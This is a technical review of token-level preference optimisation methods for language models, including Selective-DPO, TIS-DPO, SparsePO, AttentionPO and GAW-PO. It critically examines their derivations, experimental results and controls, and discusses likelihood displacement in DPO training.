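$$s(y_t) = \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

and for a token in the rejected response, the sign is reversed. The reference model here is ideally a better model than the policy, so it acts as a teacher. The method, Selective-DPO, keeps the 40 percent of tokens with the highest scores and applies the DPO loss to them. For chosen responses, this is the same difference in loss that Lin and colleagues used to select tokens in pretraining.

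If the policy gives "42" a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the token's score is ln 2 = 0.69. If both give "The" a probability of 0.6, its score is zero. The method can also find confident errors, which ConfPO misses. A wrong "41" with a probability of 0.95 under the policy and 0.02 under the teacher scores ln 47.5 = 3.86, and would be among the first tokens selected.

Dong trained models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters on a public set of 80,000 preference pairs for two epochs (passes through the data), with β = 0.01. The paper doesn't name the models. The Distill-DPO baseline learns from the same large teachers without selecting tokens.

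| Policy | Training | Reference model | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | None | None | 12.1 | 6.89 |
| 0.5B | DPO | Starting model | 13.4 | 6.95 |
| 0.5B | Selective-DPO | 0.5B instruct model | 14.5 | 7.04 |
| 0.5B | Distill-DPO | 10B instruct model | 20.3 | 7.12 |
| 0.5B | Selective-DPO | 10B instruct model | 22.5 | 7.34 |
| 3B | None | None | 15.3 | 7.35 |
| 3B | DPO | Starting model | 16.6 | 7.43 |
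| 3B | Selective-DPO | 3B instruct model | 17.9 | 7.54 |
| 3B | Distill-DPO | 33B instruct model | 24.7 | 7.67 |
| 3B | Selective-DPO | 33B instruct model | 26.9 | 7.93 |

Selective-DPO did much better with a stronger reference model. With the large teachers as references, it scored 9.1 and 10.3 points higher than DPO on Arena-Hard. Dong attributes this to more accurate token scores, but Distill-DPO gained 6.9 and 8.1 points over DPO with the same teachers. That leaves 2.2 points for selection at each size, about one standard error of a single win rate.

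Even those 2.2 points are uncertain given the ablations, which all used the smaller policy with the 10B teacher. Arena-Hard win rates were 18.7 percent when training on 20 percent of the tokens, 22.5 with 40 percent, 20.9 with 60 percent and 19.3 with 80 percent. Distill-DPO, which trains on all tokens, scored 20.3, so the decline after 40 percent doesn't continue all the way to full-token training. Changing β alone moved the win rate between 17.9 and 22.5 percent, a larger difference than the one credited to selection. The paper has no random-selection control and no error bars.

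The absolute scores are also surprising. Before preference training, the anonymous 0.5B model scored 12.1 percent on Arena-Hard, close to the 12.6 percent that Yoon and colleagues report for Mistral Instruct, a model 14 times its size. Nobody can check this score without knowing which model it was. Dong also saw scores fall on IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions, but gives no figures. He suspects that training focused too much on subjective preferences such as style.

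### Renewing the selection during training

SePO chooses its tokens once, before training the policy, whereas ConfPO and Selective-DPO choose tokens at each training step. ConfPO trains for one epoch, so it still selects tokens only once for each pair. Choosing at each step only means that a partly trained policy, instead of the original one, selects the tokens for later pairs. Selective-DPO trains for two epochs, so it selects tokens twice for each pair.

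The methods also respond differently as the policy learns. Selective-DPO gives a token lower priority once the policy's probability for it approaches the teacher's, whether the token belongs to a chosen or a rejected response. ConfPO drops a chosen token when it becomes likely, but a rejected token stays more firmly in the selection as it becomes less likely. SePO's selection is fixed, so it can't adapt to what the policy has learned, but this avoids feedback between training and selection and lets one set of scores serve several policies.

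No experiment here isolates the effect of reselecting tokens as the model changes. A simple test would use the starting model to choose ConfPO's tokens for the whole dataset, then train on that fixed selection. The closest evidence comes from token weighting, where Zhao and colleagues found that weights frozen early in training did little better than plain DPO.

Zhao and colleagues also report results for TGDPO, a stronger fixed baseline that takes its token rewards from a model that has already finished training. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct with PairRM labels, TGDPO scored 34.3 percent on Arena-Hard, about three points above the frozen weights but more than eight below the weights they kept updating. On two smaller models, with 2 and 3 billion parameters, the updated weights and TGDPO each scored higher in two of the four comparisons on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. They trained these models with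 LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network, so the smaller advantage could come from either the model size or the training method.

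## Weighting tokens by estimated importance (TIS-DPO, SparsePO and AttentionPO)

Token weighting gives every token its own coefficient in the loss. This avoids two problems with token selection, which drops a token entirely if it wrongly ranks it below the cut-off, and counts all selected tokens equally even if some rank much higher than others. The main methods differ in how they get the coefficients. TIS-DPO compares two models, one biased toward preferred responses and the other toward dispreferred ones. SparsePO learns the weights together with the policy, and AttentionPO takes them from a model's attention as it compares the two responses.

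TIS-DPO and SparsePO use almost the same loss. Both extend TDPO (Token-level DPO), which adds to DPO a measure of how far the policy has moved at each position:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t w_t\,\rho_t(y_w)-\beta\sum_t w_t\,\rho_t(y_l)-\eta\Big), \qquad \eta=\beta\sum_t v_t D_t(y_w)-\beta\sum_t v_t D_t(y_l)$$

Here ρ is the token log-ratio, and *D_t* is the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities for the next token at position *t*. Setting all the weights *w* and *v* to one gives TDPO. TIS-DPO uses the same weights for *w* and *v*, while SparsePO can learn the two sets separately.

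### The theory behind TIS-DPO

The name stands for token-level importance sampling. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, start from a theorem about noisy data, meaning pairs in which the chosen response has a lower average token reward than the rejected one. Let Δ be the expected lead of the chosen response's average over the rejected one's, *n_w* and *n_l* the lengths, and *c_w* and *c_l* the widths of the ranges in which the token rewards lie. The theorem limits the probability of a noisy pair:

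$$P(\text{noisy pair})\le e^{-2\Delta^2/V}, \qquad V=\frac{c_w^2}{n_w}+\frac{c_l^2}{n_l}$$

For two 100-token responses whose expected average rewards differ by 0.1, the bound is 37 percent if token rewards span a range of 1, and 78 percent if they span 2. Liu and colleagues conclude that large fluctuations in token rewards make the data noisier and training less stable.

The theorem supports this only weakly. It gives an upper limit on the noise, and a higher limit doesn't mean that the noise itself is higher. The proof also needs the token rewards to be independent, which is unrealistic for text in which each word depends on the ones before it. (The paper's own gloss on the theorem also gets one direction wrong, linking a larger gap between the average rewards to more noise, when the formula links it to less.)

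The next step defines an ideal dataset in which the next token has the same expected reward, *R\**, in every context. Nobody can collect such a dataset, but importance sampling makes it possible to estimate averages under one distribution from samples of another, by multiplying each sample by the ratio of the two probabilities. Liu and colleagues look for the distribution *D\** that is closest to the real data *D* in KL divergence and has the required expected reward. With multipliers λ and μ for the two constraints, setting the derivative to zero gives

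$$\log\frac{D^*(y_t)}{D(y_t)}+1+\lambda+\mu\,r(y_t)=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D^*(y_t)=\frac{D(y_t)}{w_t}, \qquad w_t=k\,e^{\mu r(y_t)}$$

The constant *k* makes the probabilities sum to one, and μ sets the expected reward. The reinforcement learning objective therefore divides each token's advantage by *w*. Solving for the best policy moves *w* to the other side of the equation, where it multiplies the token's log-ratio, which gives the weighted loss.

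Several steps of this argument don't apply to the method in practice. Keeping the expected reward constant would require a different *k* and μ for every context, but TIS-DPO always sets *k* to 1, and sets μ to 1 for chosen responses and −1 for rejected ones. The proof that the estimate is unbiased therefore doesn't cover the weights the method uses. The derivation of the best policy also treats *w* as the same for every token the policy might write next, even though its formula depends on that token's reward.

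The signs of μ cause a further problem. Suppose the real data contains two equally likely tokens with rewards of 1 and 0, so the expected reward is 0.5. The ideal data then has an expected reward of 0.27 with μ = 1 and 0.73 with μ = −1. Because μ is positive for good responses and negative for bad ones, the good responses are worse in the ideal dataset and the bad ones are better, which by the first theorem would make the noise bound looser. The weights are easier to defend as a heuristic than as importance sampling, since they intuitively push harder on good tokens in good answers and on bad tokens in bad answers.

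### Estimating the weights with two models

The token rewards in the formula are unknown. TIS-DPO estimates them with a model π⁺ that leans towards good responses and a model π⁻ that leans towards bad ones:

$$w_t=e^{\mu \hat r_t}, \qquad \hat r_t=\min\{U,\ \max\{L,\ g_t\}\}$$

Here *k* is already set to 1, and *g_t* is the log of the ratio of the token's probability under π⁺ to its probability under π⁻, given its context. The minimum and maximum clamp *g_t*, raising values below *L* to *L* and lowering values above *U* to *U*. In the main experiments, *L* is −0.5 and *U* is 1.5. The table shows example weights for the answers "The sum is 42" and "The sum is 41", calculated from invented probabilities.

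| Token | Response | π⁺ | π⁻ | Log of the ratio | After the clamp | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sum" | Chosen | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.00 |
| "42" | Chosen | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 3.00 |
| "sum" | Rejected | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| "41" | Rejected | 0.10 | 0.40 | −1.39 | −0.50 | 1.65 |

The word "sum" follows the same context in both responses but has a different weight in each, so its terms no longer cancel and training makes it more likely. This can also happen in SePO.

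The clamp also sets a higher range of weights for tokens in chosen responses (0.61 to 4.48) than for those in rejected responses (0.22 to 1.65). A clearly good token in a chosen response can therefore count almost three times as much as a clearly bad token in a rejected one. This protects useful words in rejected responses, but it can also shift the balance of training from rejected to chosen responses, whether or not TIS-DPO identifies the right tokens.

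Liu and colleagues tried three ways of obtaining the two models:

- **Prompts.** A single model plays both parts, with an instruction to be harmless for π⁺ and one to be harmful for π⁻. A second pair of instructions covers helpfulness. This needs no extra training.
- **Supervised fine-tuning.** One copy of the model trains on the chosen responses and another on the rejected ones.
- **DPO.** One copy trains on the preference pairs as usual, and the other trains on the same pairs with the labels swapped.

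With the DPO models, the log of the ratio is the difference between two token log-ratios, one from each training run. Like the scores discussed earlier, it therefore measures changes in outlook and does not reliably distinguish an irrelevant token from one that both models already expect.

### What TIS-DPO achieved

The main experiments trained LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B on two datasets of safety and helpfulness preferences, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, measured the share of safe answers to harmful requests. Two other models scored harmfulness (lower is better) and helpfulness on ordinary instructions. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of the DPO model. The table gives results for LLaMA2-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, including those for KTO, a preference method that doesn't need paired answers.

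| Training | Safe answers (%) | Harm score | Helpfulness score | MT-Bench (1 to 10) | Win rate against DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4 | 5.6 | 7.9 | 4.1 | |
| TDPO | 75.9 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 4.1 | 52.4 |
| KTO | 79.8 | 4.1 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 58.3 |
| TIS-DPO, prompts | 75.9 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 4.1 | 49.4 |
| TIS-DPO, fine-tuned models | 89.6 | 3.2 | 7.8 | 4.3 | 66.7 |
| TIS-DPO, DPO models | 96.7 | 0.1 | 8.0 | 4.3 | 79.3 |

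On the HH data, TIS-DPO with DPO models gave safe answers 92.6 percent of the time, compared with 56.7 percent for DPO. This is a very large gain for a change in token weights. Helpfulness hardly changed, so the model doesn't seem to have become safe by refusing ordinary requests, though a test with harmless questions that sound dangerous would be more convincing.

Some published figures look like copying errors. For LLaMA2, TDPO and the prompt version of TIS-DPO have identical scores on all four automatic measures on both datasets. On the HH data, the two TIS-DPO versions that use trained models have the same shares of safe answers for Mistral as for LLaMA2 (81.4 and 92.6 percent).

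The prompt version did better when the training data also came from the model. Liu and colleagues had LLaMA2 write the good and bad responses under the same opposing instructions, then trained on them. DPO reached 49.8 percent safe answers, compared with 68.3 percent for the prompt version and 81.3 percent for the version with DPO models. This setup is close to the best case for prompts, because the ratio compares the same two instructions that produced the text.

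For summarisation, the researchers trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. At every sampling temperature, both versions with trained models beat the dataset's preferred summaries more often than the baselines did. The version with DPO models again did best. During training, its weighted score for the chosen summaries rose, whereas under DPO the scores of both chosen and rejected summaries fell. The larger weights for chosen responses could explain part of this difference.

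In another test, with Llama 3 8B and UltraFeedback, DPO averaged 6.6 on MT-Bench. TIS-DPO averaged 6.9 with token weights estimated from fine-tuned models and 7.3 with weights estimated from DPO models.

To test whether the weights matter, Liu and colleagues replaced them in the LLaMA2 experiment. With all weights set to one, the share of safe answers fell from 96.7 to 74.9 percent, about the same as with DPO. Removing η instead lowered the share only to 95.3 percent, so nearly all of the gain depends on the weights. With random weights, the share was 21 percent.

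The random-weight result is less informative than it looks because the random values ranged from *L* = −0.5 to *U* = 1.5, while real weights are exponentials and can't be negative. If the draws were uniform, about a quarter of the tokens had negative weights, and training pushed them in the wrong direction. Shuffling the real weights within each response would have been a fairer control, since it would have kept the greater total weight on chosen responses and removed only the link between weights and particular tokens. Without that control, we can't rule out that some of the improvement from 74.9 to 96.7 percent came from the new balance between chosen and rejected responses.

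Other evidence suggests that the weights pick out relevant words. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to list the words that made a response harmless. On average, these words ranked at the 88th percentile when the weights came from DPO models, the 78th when they came from fine-tuned models and the 69th when they came from prompts. The three methods ranked in the same order on safety. GPT-4 isn't a perfect reference, though, and the sample answer in its instructions listed ordinary words such as "use" and "any" next to "unethical".

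The weights also had a flaw: in long responses, both chosen and rejected, they tended to rise with token position regardless of content. Multiplying them by a factor that shrinks by 0.5 percent per token, reaching about 0.37 at the 200th token, raised the share of safe answers to 97.9 percent.

### Learned masks in SparsePO

SparsePO needs no contrasting models. Instead, Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *SparsePO*, train a small network to produce the weights, which they call masks, from the frozen reference model's internal representation of each token. If *h* is that representation at layer *l*, the mask is

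$$m_t=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l o_l\,\text{ReLU}\big(h_t^{(l)}\cdot u^{(l)}+b^{(l)}\big)\Big)$$

where *o*, *u* and *b* are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Some tokens therefore get a mask of exactly zero, while the others keep graded weights. The share of zeros, or sparsity, isn't fixed in advance as it is in SePO. One version uses a common mask for the reward terms and the KL terms, and another learns two independent masks. A simpler variant, MaPO, does no learning and uses the reference model's average activations as weights.

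The masks are trained with the same preference loss as the policy, so they don't have to match what people care about. The reward terms lower the loss when the mask gives more weight to chosen tokens that the policy has already made more likely, or to rejected tokens that it has already made less likely. The network can therefore reduce the loss by emphasising tokens that already agree with the label, even if the policy doesn't change. Se-DPO's learned weights could create a similar feedback loop.

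Sparsity varied widely between tasks. For positive film reviews, with GPT-2 Large, the reward mask started with about 80 percent zeros, and that share fell during training, in some runs to as low as 20 percent. Christopoulou and colleagues suggest that the mask first selects the words that carry sentiment and then adds others. For Python programs, with the 1-billion-parameter StarCoder, the reward mask had far fewer zeros, and their share stayed within a few percentage points of its initial level.

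In SparsePO's experiments, sparsity between 0.2 and 0.4 worked best for code and summaries, and between 0.6 and 0.8 for helpful and harmless dialogue. SePO keeps 30 percent of tokens (a sparsity of 0.7), which by this measure suits dialogue but not code. This is consistent with SePO's weaker results on coding. The researchers argue that code needs lower sparsity because a program works only if its whole structure is correct. But a mask with few zeros could also mean that the network failed to distinguish important tokens from unimportant ones.

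The KL mask is harder to interpret. A higher β made it sparser and reduced divergence from the reference model. SparsePO attributes the lower divergence to fewer tokens being free to diverge. But in the derivation, a mask value of zero removes the KL penalty on a token, which leaves it freer to diverge. The higher β, rather than the sparser mask, probably reduced the divergence.

The performance results are mixed. On film reviews, SparsePO moved much further from the reference model than the other methods while earning similar rewards. Christopoulou and colleagues count this as an advantage because it may allow more varied text. It is a disadvantage if the goal is to earn the most reward for a given KL divergence, since the extra divergence brought no extra reward.

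For dialogue, the SparsePO paper trained Pythia 1.4B on HH and tested it on reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following benchmarks. The model's average score was 7.22 before preference training, 5.74 after DPO and 6.65 after SparsePO with a common mask. SparsePO preserved more of the model's abilities than DPO, but these tests don't measure whether the model became more helpful or harmless. SparsePO also used half the learning rate of the other methods, which could itself have helped preserve those abilities.

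Programming ability is often measured by pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes all tests. On MBPP, which also supplied the training problems, SparsePO with a common mask scored 64.8 percent on pass@100, compared with 62.4 for DPO. On HumanEval, a separate benchmark, it scored 42.7 percent, compared with 46.3 for DPO. DPO also had the higher pass@1 on both benchmarks. In summarisation, SparsePO balanced relevance and varied wording better, but did worse on a measure that combines diversity with faithfulness to the source. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the method consistently outperforms strong baselines.

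### Weights from attention in AttentionPO

At each layer, a language model updates its representation of a position by mixing in information from earlier positions, in proportions set by the attention weights. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses these weights as a measure of token importance.

AttentionPO gives the reference model the prompt and both responses, without the preference label, and prompts it to output a single token, "A" or "B", for the better response. It then derives a weight for each response token from the attention that the "A" or "B" token gives it in the last layer, averaged over the attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention mechanism. AttentionPO repeats this with the responses in the opposite order and averages the two sets of weights.

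AttentionPO rescales the attention weights within each response so that they sum to one. Models tend to give the first token a lot of attention whatever it is, an effect known as an attention sink, so AttentionPO resets that token's share to the average, 1/|*y*|, and rescales the rest. Each token's weight in the loss is its share multiplied by the response's length, so a token with 2 percent of the attention in a 200-token response has a weight of 4. The loss is otherwise the same as DPO's.

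The published statistics imply that these weights are very uneven. In the preference data for Llama 3 8B Instruct, the average chosen response has 357 tokens, and the top token in a response has 9.15% of the total weight on average, about 33 times the average token's share. Judging by the reported standard deviation of the shares, the weights are about as concentrated as if 17 tokens split all the weight equally.

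Huang and colleagues can't solve their weighted objective exactly, so they prove an upper bound on the distance between their approximate solution and the true best policy. The bound is useful only if the weights stay close to one. With weights as uneven as these, it probably exceeds the largest possible distance and so would guarantee nothing.

The training started from two versions of Llama 3 8B, the Instruct version and a Base version already fine-tuned on conversations. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses on all three benchmarks. The table gives averages over three evaluations of each trained model.

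| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw (%) | MT-Bench (1 to 10) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 8.6 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 9.7 |
| Base | DPO | 21.9 | 17.0 | 6.6 | 38.3 |
| Base | SimPO | 29.8 | 27.2 | 6.1 | 46.0 |
| Base | AttentionPO | 21.7 | 20.5 | 6.5 | 50.8 |
| Instruct | None | 33.9 | 33.2 | 6.8 | 36.9 |
| Instruct | DPO | 49.0 | 45.0 | 6.7 | 55.3 |
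| Instruct | SimPO | 57.0 | 48.2 | 6.5 | 55.9 |
| Instruct | AttentionPO | 60.2 | 57.7 | 7.1 | 52.3 |

AttentionPO had the best average rank among the methods tested, but it did not consistently beat DPO. On the Base model, it scored 12 points higher than DPO on Arena-Hard but no higher on the length-controlled AlpacaEval. On the Instruct model, it scored 11 points higher on the length-controlled AlpacaEval but three points lower on Arena-Hard. Length may explain part of the Arena-Hard gain on the Base model, since AttentionPO's answers there averaged 1,157 tokens, compared with 921 for DPO.

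Huang and colleagues compared AttentionPO, for which they tuned β, with DPO and SimPO models that Meng and colleagues had already released. Their loss would be ordinary DPO if every token had the same attention, so they could easily have run a control with uniform weights and otherwise identical settings. They didn't report one, nor did they report a run with random or shuffled weights.

Swapping token weights between models gives the best evidence that the weights themselves matter. When the Base model trained with weights from the stronger Instruct model, its Arena-Hard win rate rose from 49.7 to 58.2 percent and its length-controlled win rate rose from 21.6 to 27.0 percent. Training the Instruct model with the Base model's weights lowered its length-controlled win rate from 60.8 to 48.5 percent, about the same as with DPO.

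### Does attention show what caused the judgement?

A large attention weight means that the model drew heavily on one position in one layer, not that the word there determined the verdict. By the last layer, a position also holds information from the text before it, so attention to a full stop may reflect the whole sentence. The verdict also depends on what information the model takes from each position and on all the earlier layers.

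Researchers have argued for years about whether attention reveals a model's reasoning. According to Huang and colleagues, early work treated it as if it did, until later experiments changed the attention weights without changing the predictions. Other researchers replied that attention is still a useful, if incomplete, signal. Huang and colleagues leave the question open and say their method doesn't assume attention is interpretable.

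AttentionPO's results give some reason to doubt that its benefit comes entirely from comparing the two answers. Of the five layers tested on the Instruct model, the last gave the best results, but the first did better than the middle ones. First-layer attention can't reflect a comparison of two answers, because the model hasn't yet combined any information across the text. It can depend only on which tokens appear and where. If such weights still work fairly well, part of the benefit may come from a general preference for certain kinds of words.

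For the Base model, the most heavily weighted tokens included "True", "False", "Yes", "No", "Positive" and "Negative". These words may well matter, since they often state the answer to a question. But the model had been asked to choose between two labels, and it might have attended to these words only because they resemble labels.

AttentionPO also uses the weights even when the model's verdict disagrees with the preference label. The weights show how strongly the model attends to a token, but not whether the token makes the answer better or worse. If the model attends to a correct fact in a rejected answer because it is good, the loss lowers the probability of that fact's tokens more strongly, whereas TIS-DPO would give them less weight.

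A causal test would delete or replace the words with the most attention and check whether the verdict changes more often than after random edits. Huang and colleagues also tried an alternative to attention, in which the Instruct model divided each response into parts and rated their importance from 1 to 5. The model often failed to reproduce the text, which left only about 10,000 usable pairs out of 60,000, so they trained on these for five epochs instead of one. The resulting model did worse than AttentionPO on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench but nine points better on Arena-Hard, at 61.4 percent. These results don't clearly show that attention is a better guide to importance than the model's explicit ratings, although the different training schedules make the two hard to compare.

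### OTPO, TI-DPO and TGDPO

OTPO is named after optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a quantity from one set of places to another as efficiently as possible. It calculates token weights from distances between the model's internal representations of the tokens. Like AttentionPO, it adapts to the content of the responses and needs no additional model.

TI-DPO uses the size of a gradient to measure how strongly each token affects the model's top-scoring prediction at the end of the text. It combines this measure with a bell-shaped curve that assigns importance by position. The gradient shows which tokens influence what the model would write next, which may not be the tokens that made people prefer the response.

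TGDPO, the fixed baseline in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, also belongs to this group. Its weights come from an existing token reward, so they can't adapt as the new policy improves.

### When the estimates are wrong

Soft weights limit the damage from a bad estimate. If a selector drops the one false figure in a 300-token answer, the model learns nothing from the error. If a weighting method mistakenly gives the figure a weight of 0.3 instead of 2, training still penalizes it, though less than it should. But the other tokens keep some weight too. Even with a correct weight of 2 on the figure and 0.3 on everything else, the 299 remaining tokens have 98 percent of the total weight.

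The amount of irrelevant signal that remains depends more on how unequal the weights are than on whether any are zero. TIS-DPO's clamp limits each token's weight to at most 7.4 times that of any other token in the same response. AttentionPO has no such limit, and by the estimate above it concentrates training on fewer tokens than SePO, which would keep 107 of 357. A method with soft weights can therefore be as vulnerable to wrong importance estimates as one that selects tokens.

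Some experimental evidence supports keeping weights moderate. When Liu and colleagues widened TIS-DPO's clamp to between −4 and 8, which allows weights of almost 3,000, the share of safe answers fell from 96.7 to 91.8 percent and the win rate against DPO fell from 79.3 to 69.4 percent.

Christopoulou and colleagues compared soft and hard masks on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. The benchmark average was 8.14 with the learned soft mask, 7.51 with random weights between zero and one, and 7.01 with a learned mask of only zeros and ones. But changing a single regularisation setting moved the learned soft mask's average between 7.46 and 8.14, so its lead over random weights may be due to tuning. The hard mask may have done worst because a function that jumps from zero to one is difficult to train.

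## Sparing useful tokens in rejected responses (GAW-PO)

The good parts of a rejected response, such as a sound plan, correct facts or clear formatting, often appear in the chosen response too. DPO penalises them along with the errors, which can also make the chosen response less likely. GAW-PO, a token weighting method, weakens the penalty on a rejected token if making that token less likely would also tend to make the chosen response less likely.

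### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement when training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses. The probabilities of all possible responses add to one, so some other responses must become more likely. The displacement is benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

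Catastrophic displacement can happen with a single prompt and one-token responses. The researchers gave OLMo-1B a statement, asked whether it agreed, and trained it to prefer "No" to "Never". Averaged over ten prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most. The loss could still improve because the log-probability of "Never" fell even further.

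DPO had a similar effect when it was used to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. The model had written both responses in each pair, and for over 70 percent of the prompts both were refusals, so DPO was lowering the probability of one refusal to favour another.

The cause seems to be how similarly the model represents the two responses. Razin and colleagues measure this similarity by summing the model's internal representations over all positions in each response, taking the inner product of the two sums, and subtracting the chosen sum's inner product with itself. On groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, a higher score went with a larger fall in the chosen responses' log-probability. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict the fall. A method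 that spares only words that appear in both responses could therefore miss much of the interference.

A fall in the chosen response's probability isn't always a problem. DPO has often improved general instruction following, and Razin and colleagues take this as a sign that the fall is often harmless there. In their refusal experiment, they prevented the damage by training only on the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores. This needs no token weights, but it discards the other 95 percent of the pairs.

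### When both probabilities fall

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, describe the mechanism in terms of gradients and call it gradient entanglement. Let *g_w* be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and *g_l* that of the rejected response's. A small DPO step moves the parameters by *C*(*g_w* − *g_l*), where *C* is a positive number that depends on the learning rate, β and the current log-ratios. To a first approximation, the log-probabilities change by

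$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The inner product ⟨*g_w*, *g_l*⟩ is positive when raising the probability of one response would also raise that of the other. Both probabilities fall when

$$\|g_w\|^2<\langle g_w,g_l\rangle<\|g_l\|^2$$

If the two outer terms are swapped, both probabilities rise. The gap between the log-probabilities grows by *C*‖*g_w* − *g_l*‖² in either case, so the loss can't be used to tell the two cases apart. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected response often had the larger gradient. In their summarisation experiments with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, both log-probabilities tended to fall under DPO.

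A model with just two parameters is enough to show how token weights could help. Suppose the chosen response has the gradient (2, 0). The rejected response consists of a useful token with the gradient (3, 0) and an error with the gradient (0, 2), so its total gradient is (3, 2). The inner product is 6, which lies between 4 and 13, the squared lengths of the two gradients. With *C* = 1, one step has these effects:

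| Weight on the useful token | Weight on the error | Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | −7 | +5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +1 | −2.5 | +3.5 |

Halving the penalty on the whole rejected response makes the chosen response more likely, but the gap between the two grows much less. Halving it only on the useful token makes the chosen response just as likely and preserves more of the gap.

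In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) simply multiply the rejected response's entire log-ratio by a factor below one. They prove that the benefit to the chosen response depends on the inner product of the chosen and rejected responses' gradients. This product was positive for 71.4 percent of UltraFeedback test pairs with a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, so a weaker penalty should usually help the chosen response, though it also narrows the gap between the two responses. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) also act on whole responses, limiting the rejected one's influence on the loss.

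Yuan and colleagues give a reason to work at the level of tokens. They analysed pairs of responses that differ in one word in the middle, like the "42" and "41" answers. If the later shared words are at least as likely in the chosen response as in the rejected one, a DPO step makes the correct word more likely but the later words in the chosen response less likely. The longer the shared ending, the more probability the chosen response loses.

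Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages. The chosen response became more likely when it was only the word "Positive", but less likely when it was "Positive sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients of "positive" and "negative" pointed in somewhat opposite directions, while the gradients of the words shared by both responses were strongly aligned. They therefore suggest training only on the tokens that distinguish the two responses.

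However, the chosen response lost probability in these tests even though the condition for a fall was not met. The researchers suspect that the first-order approximation was too loose. The theory also predicts that the chosen response should gain probability when each response is one token, but the opposite happened with "No" and "Never". The proof assumes fixed internal representations and equal odds for all plausible tokens, and neither holds when DPO trains a whole network. The inner product is a reasonable guide to interference, but it can't reliably predict which way a probability will move.

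### How GAW-PO calculates the weights

*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) applies the inner product to individual rejected tokens. It calculates all the weights once, before training, using the starting model.

GAW-PO computes each token's gradient over a probe of about 160 million parameters, because using all 7 billion model parameters would take too much compute. The probe is a PiSSA adapter of rank 64, which represents the largest components of each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. It only supplies gradients and is never trained, while the later DPO stage trains the full model.

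The calculation has four steps:

1. For each chosen response, add up the gradients of its tokens' log-probabilities. Multiply each by 1/(2(1 − *p*)) first, where *p* is the token's probability. Without this correction, the few surprising tokens would dominate the total.
2. Average the totals over all the preference pairs to get a direction for the whole dataset.
3. For each rejected token, compute the gradient of its log-probability. Take its dot product with the total for the paired chosen response and with the dataset average, and keep the larger of the two as the score *s_t*.
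4. Divide the score by the largest absolute score in the same response, reverse its sign and apply the sigmoid function:

$$s_t=\max\big(\langle g_t^-,g_{\text{pair}}^+\rangle,\ \langle g_t^-,g_{\text{global}}^+\rangle\big), \qquad w_t=\sigma\Big(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\Big)$$

The training loss is the DPO loss with these weights on the rejected tokens. Every chosen token keeps a weight of one.

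Suppose a rejected answer reads "The sum is 41, as required", where 41 is wrong, and the largest absolute token score in the answer is 10. If the comma's gradient has a dot product of 6 with the paired chosen response and 8 with the dataset average, its score is the larger value, 8. Its ratio is then 0.8 and its weight is 1/(1 + *e*^0.8) = 0.31. If "41" has dot products of −5 and −3, its score is −3, its ratio is −0.3 and its weight is 0.57. The comma therefore receives 31 percent of its ordinary DPO penalty, and the wrong number receives 57 percent.

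Keeping the larger score favors protecting tokens, because one positive dot product is enough to lower a token's weight. The larger score came from the paired response for 79 percent of tokens and from the dataset average for the other 21 percent.

The formula allows less contrast between tokens than the description suggests. The ratio always lies between −1 and 1, so the weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Every rejected token therefore receives only part of the penalty, and the largest weight is at most 2.7 times the smallest. A rejected token that the model already predicts with near certainty has a tiny gradient, so its score is close to zero and its weight is close to 0.5, however useful the token is. Many of the weights are therefore probably close to 0.5, and the average weight was 0.489.

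Scaling by the largest score in each response also hides differences between responses. If all the dot products in one response are tiny, the method still scales them to the same range as those in a response with strong interference.

Dutulescu and colleagues illustrate the weights with three rejected answers. One answer put a JSON list inside a code block, although the prompt asked for the list alone. The block's opening marker received a high weight and its closing marker a lower one. In a chemistry answer, the word "acid" had a low weight where it was correct and a high one where it was wrong. The penalty tended to be strongest where an error began, which fits the pattern Jiang and colleagues found in wrong phrases. Three examples are too few to show how often the weights are right.

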